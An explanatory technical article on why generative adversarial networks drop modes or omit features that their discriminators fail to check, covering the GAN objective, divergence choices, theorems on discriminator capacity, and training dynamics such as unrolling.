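# How generative adversarial networks learn to omit features that discriminators fail to check

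## How the adversarial game works and what counts as an omission

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of real examples, usually images, to produce new ones of the same kind. It has two neural networks, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image and a discriminator that scores an image by the estimated probability that it came from the real collection. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's parameters so that its scores better separate real images from generated ones and adjusting the generator's parameters so that its images score higher. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police.

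A counterfeiter who prints flawless ten-euro notes but never a twenty will pass every inspection of a single note. A generator can likewise leave out people, small objects or whole types of scene while each image it produces looks real. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps so many different inputs to the same output that it can't match the variety of the data. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, 2026) still describes this loss of variety as the central concern with adversarial training.

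### Where adversarial training is in use

Most of the leading image generators are now diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps. Adversarial training is still used where speed or sharp detail matters. A GAN needs one pass through its network per image, whereas Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues say a good diffusion sample usually takes tens to hundreds. Developers therefore often distil a diffusion model, which means they train a faster model to match its output. Some methods for making fast image and video models add a discriminator at this stage.

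Discriminators also help train image decoders, the networks that turn a compressed code back into pixels. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) describe the best-known design, VQ-GAN, in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*. In VQ-GAN, a convolutional network learns a codebook of visual parts, a transformer learns how to arrange them, and a discriminator helps keep the parts perceptually faithful. The survey also covers image translation, where the generator receives an image instead of random numbers and turns, for example, a sketch into a face or a satellite photograph into a map. In many of these systems, the discriminator's score is only one term in the generator's training signal, called the adversarial loss.

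### The loss and one training step

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the game as a single formula, which the discriminator $D$ maximises and the generator $G$ minimises:

$$\min_G\,\max_D\;V(D,G),\qquad V(D,G)=\mathbb E_{\text{real }x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{random }z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $z$ is a list of random numbers, $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from it, and $D$ is the discriminator's score, between 0 and 1. The first term is the average of $\log D$ over real images, and the second is the average of $\log(1-D)$ over generated ones. Both approach their maximum of zero when real images score near 1 and generated images near 0. If the discriminator cannot tell real images from generated ones and returns ½ for everything, the total is $-\log 4$, about −1.39.

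One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random vectors and run them through the generator.
2. Draw an equally large batch of real images.
3. Score both batches, and move the discriminator's parameters a small distance in the direction that raises $V$. The generator stays fixed.
4. Draw fresh random vectors, generate and score a new batch, and move the generator's parameters in the direction that lowers the second term. The discriminator stays fixed.

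The algorithm allows several rounds of the first three operations before the fourth; the 2014 experiments used one round, which takes the least computation. In practice, the fourth operation usually optimizes a different quantity. Early in training, the generated images are poor and score near zero, where $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is almost flat. At a score of 0.01, its slope has a magnitude of only 0.01, measured against the discriminator's raw output before conversion to a score between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed raising $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point.

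Real images enter this procedure only through the discriminator's update. The generator's update depends on them indirectly, by way of the score, and the chain rule gives the exact route:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\log D(G(z)) = \frac{1}{D(G(z))}\;\nabla_x D(x)\Big|_{x=G(z)}\cdot\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters. The middle factor measures how the score changes when the pixels change. If the pixel changes that would begin to form a person leave the score where it was, the factor is zero in that direction and the generator's parameters get no push towards people. A property of images on which the score does not depend is an unchecked feature.

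In the formula, the discriminator also scores each image separately. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that, as a result, nothing in the discriminator's gradients pushes the generator's outputs to differ from one another. A textbook by Lu (2026) gives the example of a generator that draws only the digit 8. Every 8 is a plausible handwritten digit, and no single image shows that the other nine digits are missing.

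The same holds for a church without people, which many real photographs show. An ideal discriminator would still score such images slightly below ½, because the generator makes them more often than photographers do. But it would have to learn that difference in frequency from many examples, since it can't be seen in any single image.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with unlimited capacity, the game has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and so omits nothing. Capacity is how many distinctions a network can represent, and it is often measured by the number of parameters. Real training uses finite networks, finite data and a discriminator that has not reached its optimum, so omissions must come from one or more of these limits.

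### Omission, distortion and how to count them

An omission is a feature that is absent from generated images, or much rarer in them than in real ones, whereas a distortion is a feature that is present but badly drawn. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues audited generators of bedrooms and churches and found that the missing objects, including people, were "simply not rendered at all" rather than rendered as smears or noise. A distorted face is visible in a single image, but detecting an omission requires either statistics over many images or inversion, the search for the input or internal state with which a generator best reproduces a given real photograph.

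The largest omissions are whole kinds of image, such as the nine digits missing in Lu's example. Researchers call each distinct kind of example in the data a mode. Mode dropping is the failure to produce some modes, and mode collapse is the severe form, in which few are left. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in a footnote in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* and then use the two terms interchangeably, as much of the literature does. A generator can also omit objects within a scene, as when it still produces church photographs but leaves out the people.

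An omission can also be smaller, such as an attribute or a detail. *AdaGAN* (2017) trains a series of generators, each time giving more weight to the real examples that earlier generators covered poorly. In a set of handwritten digits, the extra weight often went to digits with thick, thin, vertical or diagonal strokes. A generator can evidently produce all ten digits and still leave out common ways of writing them, which a count of digit classes would not show.

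A generator that works from an input can also lose information from that input. For example, a path visible in a satellite photograph may be missing from the map generated from it. Lu describes a related loss in conditional GANs, which take a label, a text or past data as an extra input. When the discriminator is imperfect, the network that encodes this input can discard essential parts of it. Lu considers the problem negligible only when the discriminator is fully trained, and expects it mainly where real data are scarce, as in financial time series.

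A generator of three-dimensional heads can also fail because its discriminator receives only flat pictures of the head from certain camera angles. If those pictures never show the back of the head, the discriminator's score cannot depend on what is there. The back of the head is then completely unchecked, and neither a larger discriminator nor more training on the same views would change that.

The standard measure of image quality, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), compares summary statistics of real and generated images, with lower values better. It combines realism and coverage in one number, so a good score can hide poor coverage. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore argue for reporting recall, the share of real images that lie close to something the generator produces. In their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, has a slightly better FID than EDM,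 a diffusion model (1.86 against 1.96), but lower recall (0.467 against 0.618). Recall can fall either because the generator leaves out some kind of image or because it draws that kind very badly, and it can't be used to identify what is missing.

Researchers get a cleaner count with StackedMNIST, an artificial test that places three randomly chosen handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels of one image. This gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 equally common modes. A separately trained classifier identifies the digits in each generated image, and researchers count how many of the 1,000 combinations appear.

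The test has two known weaknesses. Under the usual rule, as *InfoMax-GAN* (2020) states it, one generated image is enough to count a mode as present, so a combination that is a hundred times too rare still passes. Papers therefore also report how far the frequencies stray from equal shares. The second weakness is worse for the present purpose, because badly distorted images can look like full coverage. *AdaGAN* reports that simple GANs appeared to cover all 1,000 modes partly because they drew the digits so poorly that the classifier returned random labels.

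### Three explanations to tell apart

A generator may omit a feature because the discriminator's score does not respond to it. The gradient towards the feature is then zero, and the generator can reach a high score without it. This should be more common when the discriminator has low capacity, and Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) found results consistent with this in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*. On StackedMNIST, the generator produced an average of 628 of the 1,000 modes when the discriminator was half its size, and about 31 when the discriminator was a quarter of its size. *InfoMax-GAN* offers the plausible explanation that a smaller discriminator is easier to fool with just a few modes.

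But the same experiment shows that the discriminator's small size doesn't fully explain the missing modes. Metz and colleagues kept the quarter-size discriminator and changed only the generator's update, computing it against the discriminator as it would be ten updates later. The number of modes the generator produced rose from about 31 to 327, so the small discriminator could support far more modes than ordinary training had achieved.

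Alternatively, the score may respond to the feature but penalise a bad drawing of it more than its absence. Suppose a church with a well-drawn visitor scores 0.50, an empty church 0.45 and a church with a smeared figure 0.10. With the loss $-\log D$, removing the smeared figure lowers the generator's loss from 2.30 to 0.80, and drawing the figure properly would lower it by only about 0.1 more, so the generator can get most of the improvement by leaving people out. Bau and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that a GAN can ignore classes that are too hard and still produce images of high average quality. However, their methods examine only the generator, so they cannot show how the discriminator scored a failed attempt. Making the discriminator more sensitive to people would help if it had not been checking for them, but could make matters worse if the generator had stopped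 drawing people because bad figures were penalised.

The remaining explanation involves the generator and the course of training. The generator may lack the capacity to draw the feature along with everything else. Metz and colleagues note that a generator that drops some modes has more capacity for the rest. Or the generator may once have been able to draw the feature, or been close to it, and lost that ability during training. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) describes why the feature would then stay lost. The generator's gradient comes from the images it currently produces. If almost none of them lie near a minor mode, the generator gets almost no gradient toward that mode, even when the discriminator would give it a high score. Total collapse is even harder to undo because, according to Salimans and colleagues, gradient descent cannot separate outputs that have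 become identical.

These explanations can also produce one another. If training never pushes a generator to draw people, it won't learn to draw them. Inversion will then fail on a photograph of a person, which will look like a lack of capacity even though the cause was a feature the discriminator didn't check. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to keep the generator's design fixed, change what the discriminator can check, and train again.

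## Theory of the objective: what leaving something out costs the generator

A generator that leaves people out of its images of churches has a higher loss, and if the discriminator is optimal, one can calculate the increase exactly. But a generator that draws people badly gets a lower loss by leaving them out, even when the discriminator checks for them perfectly. A discriminator of limited size allows more omissions, though the theorems about such discriminators mostly concern something subtler than a missing object.

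### The best possible discriminator

Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the frequency of an image $x$ among real photographs and $p_g(x)$ its frequency among generated ones (strictly, these are probability densities). While the generator stays fixed, the image contributes

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

to the value that the discriminator maximises. An exercise in Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) asks readers to imagine a discriminator whose score can take any value for each image, independently of its score for every other image. Such a discriminator can maximise each contribution separately. The derivative is zero where $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1-D(x))$, which gives the optimal discriminator that Goodfellow and colleagues derived:

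$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

An image scores ½ if it is equally common in both collections, and ⅓ if the generator makes it twice as often as photographers do. A photograph unlike anything the generator makes scores 1, and a generated image unlike any photograph scores 0.

Putting these scores back into the formula for the game shows what the generator is minimising. The result needs a measure of how far one distribution is from another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

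$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is the average of the log ratio between the two frequencies, over examples drawn from $p$. If $m$ is an equal mixture of real and generated images, the generator's loss against the optimal discriminator is

$$-\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g)$$

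JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two KL terms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.693, when they have no image in common. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes that its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) concludes that the generator is not maximising likelihood, the usual aim in fitting a statistical model to data. This difference matters a great deal for omissions.

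### A generator that cannot draw people

Suppose 30% of real church photographs contain people. A generator draws empty churches perfectly, but every person it tries to draw comes out as a smear that appears in no real photograph. It could leave people out of all its images or put smeared figures in 30% of them.

| Kind of image | Real photographs | Generator that omits people | Generator that draws smears |
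|---|---|---|---|
| Empty church | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Church with convincing people | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Church with smeared figures | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

If the generator omits people, the equal mixture consists of 85% empty churches and 15% churches with people. The divergence is then

$$\tfrac12\left[0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.85}+0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.15}\right]+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{1}{0.85} \approx 0.036+0.081 = 0.117$$

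in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If it draws smears, the empty churches match and contribute nothing. The real people and the smears each appear in only one of the two collections, so the divergence is $0.3\ln 2$, or 0.208 nats. The loss itself rises by twice these amounts, from −1.386 for a perfect generator to −1.152 with people left out and −0.970 with smears. Leaving people out is clearly the better choice.

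A compromise with fewer smears does not help either. The optimal discriminator scores every smear 0, so a smear contributes $\ln(1-0)=0$ to the generator's loss. When people are absent, an empty church scores $0.7/1.7$, about 0.41, and contributes $\ln 0.59$, about −0.53. The generator is trained to minimize this loss, so replacing any smear with an empty church is an improvement. The more common $-\log D$ loss favors the same replacement more strongly, since it is 0.89 for an empty church and infinite for a smear with a score of 0.

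The discriminator in this example does check for people. It gives the highest possible score to a church with convincingly drawn people and marks down the empty churches because there are too many of them. The generator omits people only because it cannot draw them.

By the same formula, a generator gains little from including a rare feature. The penalty for omitting one is roughly 0.35 times the share of photographs that contain it, and the penalty for drawing it badly is about twice that. For a feature that appears in 1% of photographs, the penalties are about 0.0035 and 0.0069 nats. A generator could gain more by slightly improving the stonework in every image than by learning to draw an object that rarely appears.

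### When some of the drawings pass

A generator that fails every time is an extreme case. Suppose instead that each figure it attempts has a chance $q$ of being indistinguishable from a real one, and that it attempts people in a share $a$ of its images. It then produces $1-a$ empty churches, $aq$ churches with convincing people and $a(1-q)$ churches with smears. At the best choice of $a$, making slightly more or slightly fewer attempts leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

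$$q\,\ln\frac{aq}{0.3+aq} = \ln\frac{1-a}{1.7-a}$$

As $a$ approaches zero, the left side falls without limit, because the discriminator scores the first few convincing images of people close to 1. If any drawings of people pass, the generator therefore always gains by attempting some. But if any fail, the best share stays below 30%, so the generator should draw too few people rather than none.

With a pass rate of one half, the generator should attempt people in 22.8% of images, so a convincing person appears in 11.4% of images instead of 30%. With a pass rate of one in ten, it should attempt people in only 1.4% of images, and about one image in 700 contains a convincing person. An auditor would reasonably call that an omission, although the generator can draw people and the discriminator rewards them.

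The calculation assumes that the pass rate is fixed and that every attempt is equally likely to fail. In practice, training can raise the pass rate, and failures are likely to depend on what the generator is drawing. If distant figures usually pass and close ones usually fail, the easiest response is to keep the distant figures and drop the close ones. A count of images with people could then look normal even though close figures are missing.

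### Forward and reverse KL on the same numbers

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, and the two orders give opposite advice here. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$, is the quantity that maximum-likelihood training minimises. It averages over real photographs, so it charges for every kind of photograph that the generator makes too rarely. In the church example it is

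$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{1-a}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{a}+0.3\ln\frac{1}{q}$$

The pass rate appears only in the last term, which doesn't depend on $a$. The minimum is therefore at $a=0.3$ however badly the generator draws people, and a model trained this way would produce smears rather than leave people out.

Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$, averages over generated images. A smear that never occurs among real photographs makes it infinite, while omitting people altogether costs only $\ln(1/0.7)$, or 0.357 nats. Unless every drawing passes, the best response is to draw nobody. The Jensen–Shannon divergence falls between the two, as the best share of images in which to attempt people shows:

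| Chance that a drawn figure passes | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 22.8% | 0% |
| 20% | 30% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 0% | infinite for any share | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, forward KL does not distinguish smears from omission because neither produces a convincing person. The same difficulty arises more generally. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2018) points out that natural images probably lie close to a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Forward KL is infinite unless the generator's output covers that surface, so it can fail to distinguish a nearly complete generator from a very incomplete one. Developers therefore can't simply swap it into an ordinary GAN to prevent omissions.

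### Discriminators of limited size

The discussion so far has assumed an ideal discriminator, which nobody can build. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes the discriminator used in practice, a network with a fixed set of parameters that learns from a finite set of real and generated images. Recent theory still treats the two cases separately, as in Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which has one section on the ideal GAN objective and another on finite samples and neural distances.

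Making the discriminator as powerful as possible does not solve the problem when data are finite. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) considers a generator that reproduces a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution exactly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a finite sample of real data and a finite sample from this generator is $\log 2$, its maximum, even though both samples come from the same distribution. The samples have no point in common, so an unrestricted discriminator can memorise which points belong to which. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, is also large between the samples, so a perfect generator would score poorly on both measures.

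Arora and colleagues therefore studied the comparison that a real discriminator can make. For a set $\mathcal F$ of discriminators that share one design and differ only in their parameters, they defined the neural net distance, which in its simplest form is

$$d_{\mathcal F}(p,q)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\Big|\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[D(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim q}[D(x)]\Big|$$

This is the largest difference in average score that any discriminator in the set can produce between two distributions. It behaves well on finite samples, but it can be almost zero for distributions that are very different. Suppose the discriminator has $P$ parameters and its score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of movement in them. Draw $m$ real images at random and let the generator produce only those, each equally often. Arora and colleagues proved that if

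$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c\,P\log(LP/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

for a fixed constant $c$, then with probability at least $1-e^{-P}$ no discriminator in the set separates this generator from the full distribution by more than $\epsilon$. The number of images needed grows only slightly faster than the number of parameters, while the number of distinct kinds of image in the data may be exponentially large. They titled the result "Low-capacity discriminators cannot detect lack of diversity".

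The proof combines sampling with covering:

1. Fix one discriminator. Its average score over $m$ random images is close to its average over the whole distribution, and the chance of an error above $\epsilon/4$ is at most $2e^{-\epsilon^2 m/2}$.
2. There are infinitely many settings of the parameters, so cover them with a finite grid whose points are close enough together that every setting lies within $\epsilon/8L$ of one. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about $P\log(LP/\epsilon)$.
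3. Choose $m$ large enough that the chance of error in step 1, multiplied by the number of grid points, is still tiny. The average is then accurate for every discriminator on the grid at once.
4. Any other discriminator is so close to a grid point that each of its two averages differs from the grid point's by at most $\epsilon/8$. Its total error is at most $\epsilon/2$.

The argument holds even if the discriminator sees far more than $m$ real images during training, because the limit is the number of distinctions that $P$ parameters can express.

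The theorem shows that such a generator exists. Arora and colleagues also showed that a single network with on the order of $P^2$ parameters could reach an approximate equilibrium in which the discriminator does little better than guess, provided that the basic generators can reproduce any individual image. But they stressed that ordinary training may not find this equilibrium. In a follow-up, Arora and Zhang (2017) used a test based on the birthday paradox to examine whether trained generators do produce so few distinct images.

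A more important limit for missing objects is that the theorem explains how a generator could fool the discriminator with a finite set of images, but gives no reason to expect churches without people. The generator in the proof reproduces a random sample of real images, and a random sample contains common features at about the right rate. With 10 million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a billion images, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. If 30% of photographs contain people, about 300 million of those images will too. The sample would lack most of the very rare kinds of image and most of the possible combinations of features.

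### Which features a discriminator can check

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proved in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* that surprisingly small sets of discriminators can identify a distribution uniquely. If each discriminator's average score is the same on real and generated images, the average of any weighted sum of the discriminators is too. A set therefore suffices if weighted sums of its members can approximate every bounded continuous function. The set of single-neuron networks meets this condition because weighted sums of enough neurons can approximate any such function.

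This is compatible with the capacity theorem, since Zhang and colleagues' condition guarantees only that the distance between different distributions is above zero, and it may be tiny. For single ReLU neurons, they showed that a standard measure of the difference between two distributions is at most roughly $d_{\mathcal F}^{\,2/(d+3)}$, where $d_{\mathcal F}$ is the neural distance and $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the neural distance is one millionth, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound is about 0.004 in two dimensions. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 dimensions, the bound is about 0.998, which rules out almost nothing.

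Zhang and colleagues also give an inequality that applies to individual features. Suppose a function $g$ detects people, returning 1 when an image contains them and 0 when it doesn't. If one can write $g$ as a weighted sum of discriminators in the set, with weights whose absolute values add up to $w$, then

$$\big|\mathbb E_{\text{real}}[g]-\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}[g]\big| \;\le\; w\, d_{\mathcal F}(p_{\text{data}},p_g)$$

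In the church example, the left side is 0.3 for a generator that omits people, so the distance is at least $0.3/w$. If a single discriminator can detect people, $w$ is 1 and the average scores differ by at least 0.3. If detecting people takes a combination of discriminators with total weight 1,000, the guaranteed difference is only 0.0003, which training could easily miss. A larger $w$ therefore means a weaker check on the feature. Enlarging the set of discriminators lowers $w$ or leaves it the same, which fits Metz and colleagues' finding that generators trained with larger discriminators produced more modes.

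A larger discriminator set can express more distinctions, but it can also fit more chance patterns in the sample. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error by the set's ability to fit random labels. For a fixed parametric design, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ and doesn't depend on the generator's size. The discriminator set should therefore be large enough to tell distributions apart and small enough that its results on the sample hold for the whole distribution.

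Zhang and colleagues use the same framework to interpret a puzzling result from earlier experiments by Danihelka and colleagues and by Grover and colleagues, who used generators whose likelihoods they could compute. In both sets of experiments, likelihood tended to get worse as the GAN's loss improved. A plausible explanation is that neural distances are too weak to control KL divergence, because controlling it requires discriminators that can represent the log ratio between real and generated frequencies.

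Bai and colleagues tried to escape the trade-off by matching the discriminator to the generator. The discriminator then only has to separate distributions that this kind of generator could produce, a property they called restricted approximability. In one of their cases, every layer of the generator is invertible, so one can recover the random numbers that produced an image and compute the probability of producing it. A discriminator with about two more layers than the generator can compute an image's log probability under two such generators and subtract one from the other. Bai and colleagues proved that for these discriminators, a small neural distance guarantees a small Wasserstein distance. If the modes are far apart, a generator that achieves a small neural distance must therefore produce most of them. A second construction covers generators with fewer random inputs than pixels, which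 is closer to real image models.

These guarantees need a moderate amount of data, but they also rely on the strong assumption that some generator of the chosen kind can reproduce the real distribution exactly. The church example violates that assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule out the omission of something the generator can't draw.

Bai and colleagues conjectured that poor optimisation may explain why GANs' outputs lack variety in practice. They trained GANs on a circle and a spiral in two dimensions, with ten discriminator updates for each generator update. The generators learned both shapes well, and the neural distance rose and fell with the Wasserstein distance even though the discriminators were ordinary networks. They also remarked that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a finished GAN's images from real ones, so the game had not reached its optimum. This evidence is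 suggestive, but two-dimensional curves are much simpler than photographs.

### Fooling every discriminator of practical size

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave strong evidence that even a discriminator much larger than the generator can fail to detect that the generator's output differs from the target. The paper constructed generators with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size, meaning their size grows no faster than some power of the number of inputs. Their output stays a constant Wasserstein distance away from the target, yet no discriminator of polynomial size, depth and sensitivity to its input can separate the two by more than a negligible amount.

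The construction uses a pseudorandom generator from cryptography, which stretches a short string of random bits into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. If it stretches 1,000 bits to 2,000, it can produce at most $2^{1000}$ of the $2^{2000}$ possible strings, so it omits nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues group the output bits into numbers between 0 and 1 and feed these to a network that would reproduce the target distribution exactly if the numbers were truly random. If a discriminator could distinguish the resulting images from samples of the target distribution, then running the network followed by the discriminator would distinguish the pseudorandom bits from truly random ones.

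The proof assumes, without proof, that local pseudorandom generators exist. In these generators, each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits. Cryptographers widely believe that they exist, and several broad families of attack provably fail against the leading candidate, a construction by Goldreich. Chen and colleagues implemented Goldreich's generator and found that a discriminator trained by standard methods couldn't tell its output from uniformly random bits. They acknowledge that training may have missed a better discriminator.

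Under the assumption, the result rules out several common explanations for a generator's failure to learn its target. It concerns the true distributions, so a shortage of data can't be the cause. The failure can occur even when another generator could reproduce the target perfectly, and the discriminator may be far more complex than the generator. The target only has to be diverse, meaning that no distribution concentrated on a limited number of points comes close to it. Bai and colleagues had anticipated the problem, and restricted their generators partly because unrestricted networks can probably implement pseudorandom functions.

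However, like the generator in the capacity theorem, this one was deliberately constructed, and there is no evidence that training on photographs would produce it. It would also be extremely difficult to prove that any given generator has the property. Chen and colleagues showed that an explicit construction with an unconditional proof, even for quite restricted discriminators, could settle long-standing open problems about the power of simple circuits.

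This kind of hardness can't explain missing people either. If an auditor uses an image classifier of ordinary size and counts fewer people in generated images than in real ones, then a network of that size can compute the difference. A discriminator of similar size could in principle do the same, and by Zhang and colleagues' inequality, leaving people out would then produce a clear gap in average scores. If a trained generator still leaves them out, either it can't draw them well enough or training never produced a discriminator that checked for them.

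## Theory of training: how an omission arises and why it persists

A discriminator that is large enough to check for people may not do so at every stage of training. Even when it does, the generator may get no usable training signal towards drawing them. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for these failures, but most of the proofs concern models with only a few parameters, and the evidence from image generators is more indirect.

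### Why a missing mode sends no gradient

Suppose a generator happens to produce only empty churches early in training. Its updates use the slope of the discriminator's score at those images, so a high score for churches with people helps the generator learn to add people only if the score starts rising toward it at some of the empty churches.

A one-dimensional example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Let the real data form two equally common normal clusters centred at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let the generator produce only the cluster at 0. The optimal discriminator scores about ⅓ at 0 and almost 1 at 4. Before conversion to a value between 0 and 1, its score has the slope

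$$\frac{4}{1+e^{\,8-4x}}$$

which is 2 halfway between the clusters but only 0.0013 at 0, where the generated points are most common. With the $-\log D$ loss, the average push towards the missing cluster is about 0.06, and roughly 94% of it comes from the 16% of generated points that lie more than one unit out in that direction. If the standard deviation of both clusters is 0.5, almost no points lie in between and the average push drops to about 0.0003.

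Photographs are probably closer to the narrow clusters. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which real and generated images do not overlap. An optimal discriminator's score then rises steeply somewhere between them and is nearly flat around the generated images. In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) found that when a GAN converges well, real training images sit at wide peaks of the discriminator's score, and that the sharpness of these peaks is related to mode collapse. A wide peak around a missing mode is more likely to reach an image that the generator already makes.

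In the example, the discriminator scores the missing cluster higher than the covered one. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* argues that this difference mostly disappears in practice. Generated images are imperfect, so a strong discriminator can tell them from every real photograph, and it scores nearly all photographs close to 1 whether or not the generator produces images of that kind. The scores then no longer indicate what is missing, and the generated images are most likely to move toward the largest modes.

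Once a generator favours a few modes, training can push more of its outputs towards them, because all inputs share the same parameters. An update that improves the image for one random input also changes the images for other inputs. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) derives a formula for this influence, assuming an optimal discriminator, and shows how a few dominant inputs can draw the rest towards the same modes. The formula does not explain how a collapse starts.

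### The generator moves and the discriminator follows

Metz and colleagues proposed an explanation for how an omission begins. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator gets its lowest loss by producing only the image with the highest score, so every generator update is a small step towards collapse. The discriminator then lowers its score for that image, and the generator moves to whichever image now scores highest. On a ring of eight Gaussian clusters, a standard GAN kept moving from cluster to cluster and never gave substantial weight to more than one at a time.

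Their remedy, called unrolling, is the look-ahead update that recovered many modes on StackedMNIST. If $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ are the parameters of the two networks, $\theta_D^K$ is the discriminator after $K$ further updates and $f$ is the value of the game, the generator's gradient is

$$\frac{d f_K}{d\theta_G}=\frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_G}+\frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

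The first term treats the updated discriminator as fixed. The second measures how the discriminator would respond to a change in the generator. If the generator concentrates on one cluster, the discriminator will soon lower its score there, and the second term penalizes the generator for this in advance. Running extra discriminator updates between generator updates gives only the first term.

With ten unrolled steps, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters on the ring and stayed there. Metz and colleagues also tried the updated discriminator without the second term. This worked less well, so the benefit doesn't come only from a better-trained discriminator.

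"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" reports similar behaviour in an image model chosen to be hard to train, whose generator drew handwritten digits one column at a time. Without unrolling, the generator produced nearly the same digit-like blob in every sample, then switched to another blob as training continued. With 20 unrolling steps, it produced a variety of digits.

"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" trains a conventional GAN on CIFAR-10 with 0, 1, 5 or 10 unrolled steps and uses inversion to measure how well each version can reproduce training photographs. The samples looked equally good in all four cases, but the average squared pixel error of the reconstructions fell from 0.0231 without unrolling to 0.0181 with ten steps. The ten-step version gave the best reconstruction for 61% of the photographs, and the standard version for less than 1%. All four versions used the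 same generator design, so standard training had left out images that this design could reproduce better. The comparison doesn't show that the standard generator had cycled through modes during training, because it used only finished models.

Unrolling requires computation in proportion to the number of steps, and a single step does not reliably help. On StackedMNIST with the half-size discriminator, one step lowered the average number of modes by about 100, although results varied widely between runs. In a test with coloured digits, one step also made the range of colours less faithful, and Metz and colleagues suspected that it had introduced oscillations.

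Cycling explains only some omissions. A generator that moves around the ring leaves out seven of the eight clusters at any moment, but it can produce each of them at some point in the cycle. If a feature stays absent throughout training, its absence must have another cause.

### Gradient steps can remove a check

As $K$ grows, the unrolled discriminator approaches a local optimum and the second term in the gradient vanishes. A fully optimised discriminator should therefore make unrolling unnecessary. *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2017) proved a version of this in a model small enough to analyse completely.

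The real data come from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, each with a variance of 1. The generator produces a mixture of the same form and has to learn only the two means. The discriminator consists of two intervals on the number line and outputs 1 inside them and 0 outside. Two intervals are enough because, for any two such mixtures, some pair of intervals captures the largest possible difference in probability between them.

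Li and colleagues proved that if the discriminator is set to its best possible intervals before every generator step, the generator converges to the real distribution from almost any start in which its two means differ. The proof assumes sufficiently small steps and real means that are not too close together or too far out. In practice, a GAN's discriminator only moves a short distance along its gradient before each generator step. To compare these cases in simulation, Li and colleagues placed the real means at −0.5 and 0.5, tried a grid of starting means between −1 and 1, and ran each start 120 times with random initial intervals. Ordinary gradient steps often failed. Five unrolled steps helped but still failed in many cases, whereas the optimal discriminator failed only when the two generated means started identical.

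Li and colleagues call one cause of these failures discriminator collapse. The gradient moves the right edge $r$ of an interval in proportion to $p_{\text{data}}(r)-p_g(r)$, and the left edge by the same rule with the opposite sign. Each edge therefore responds only to the two densities at its own position.

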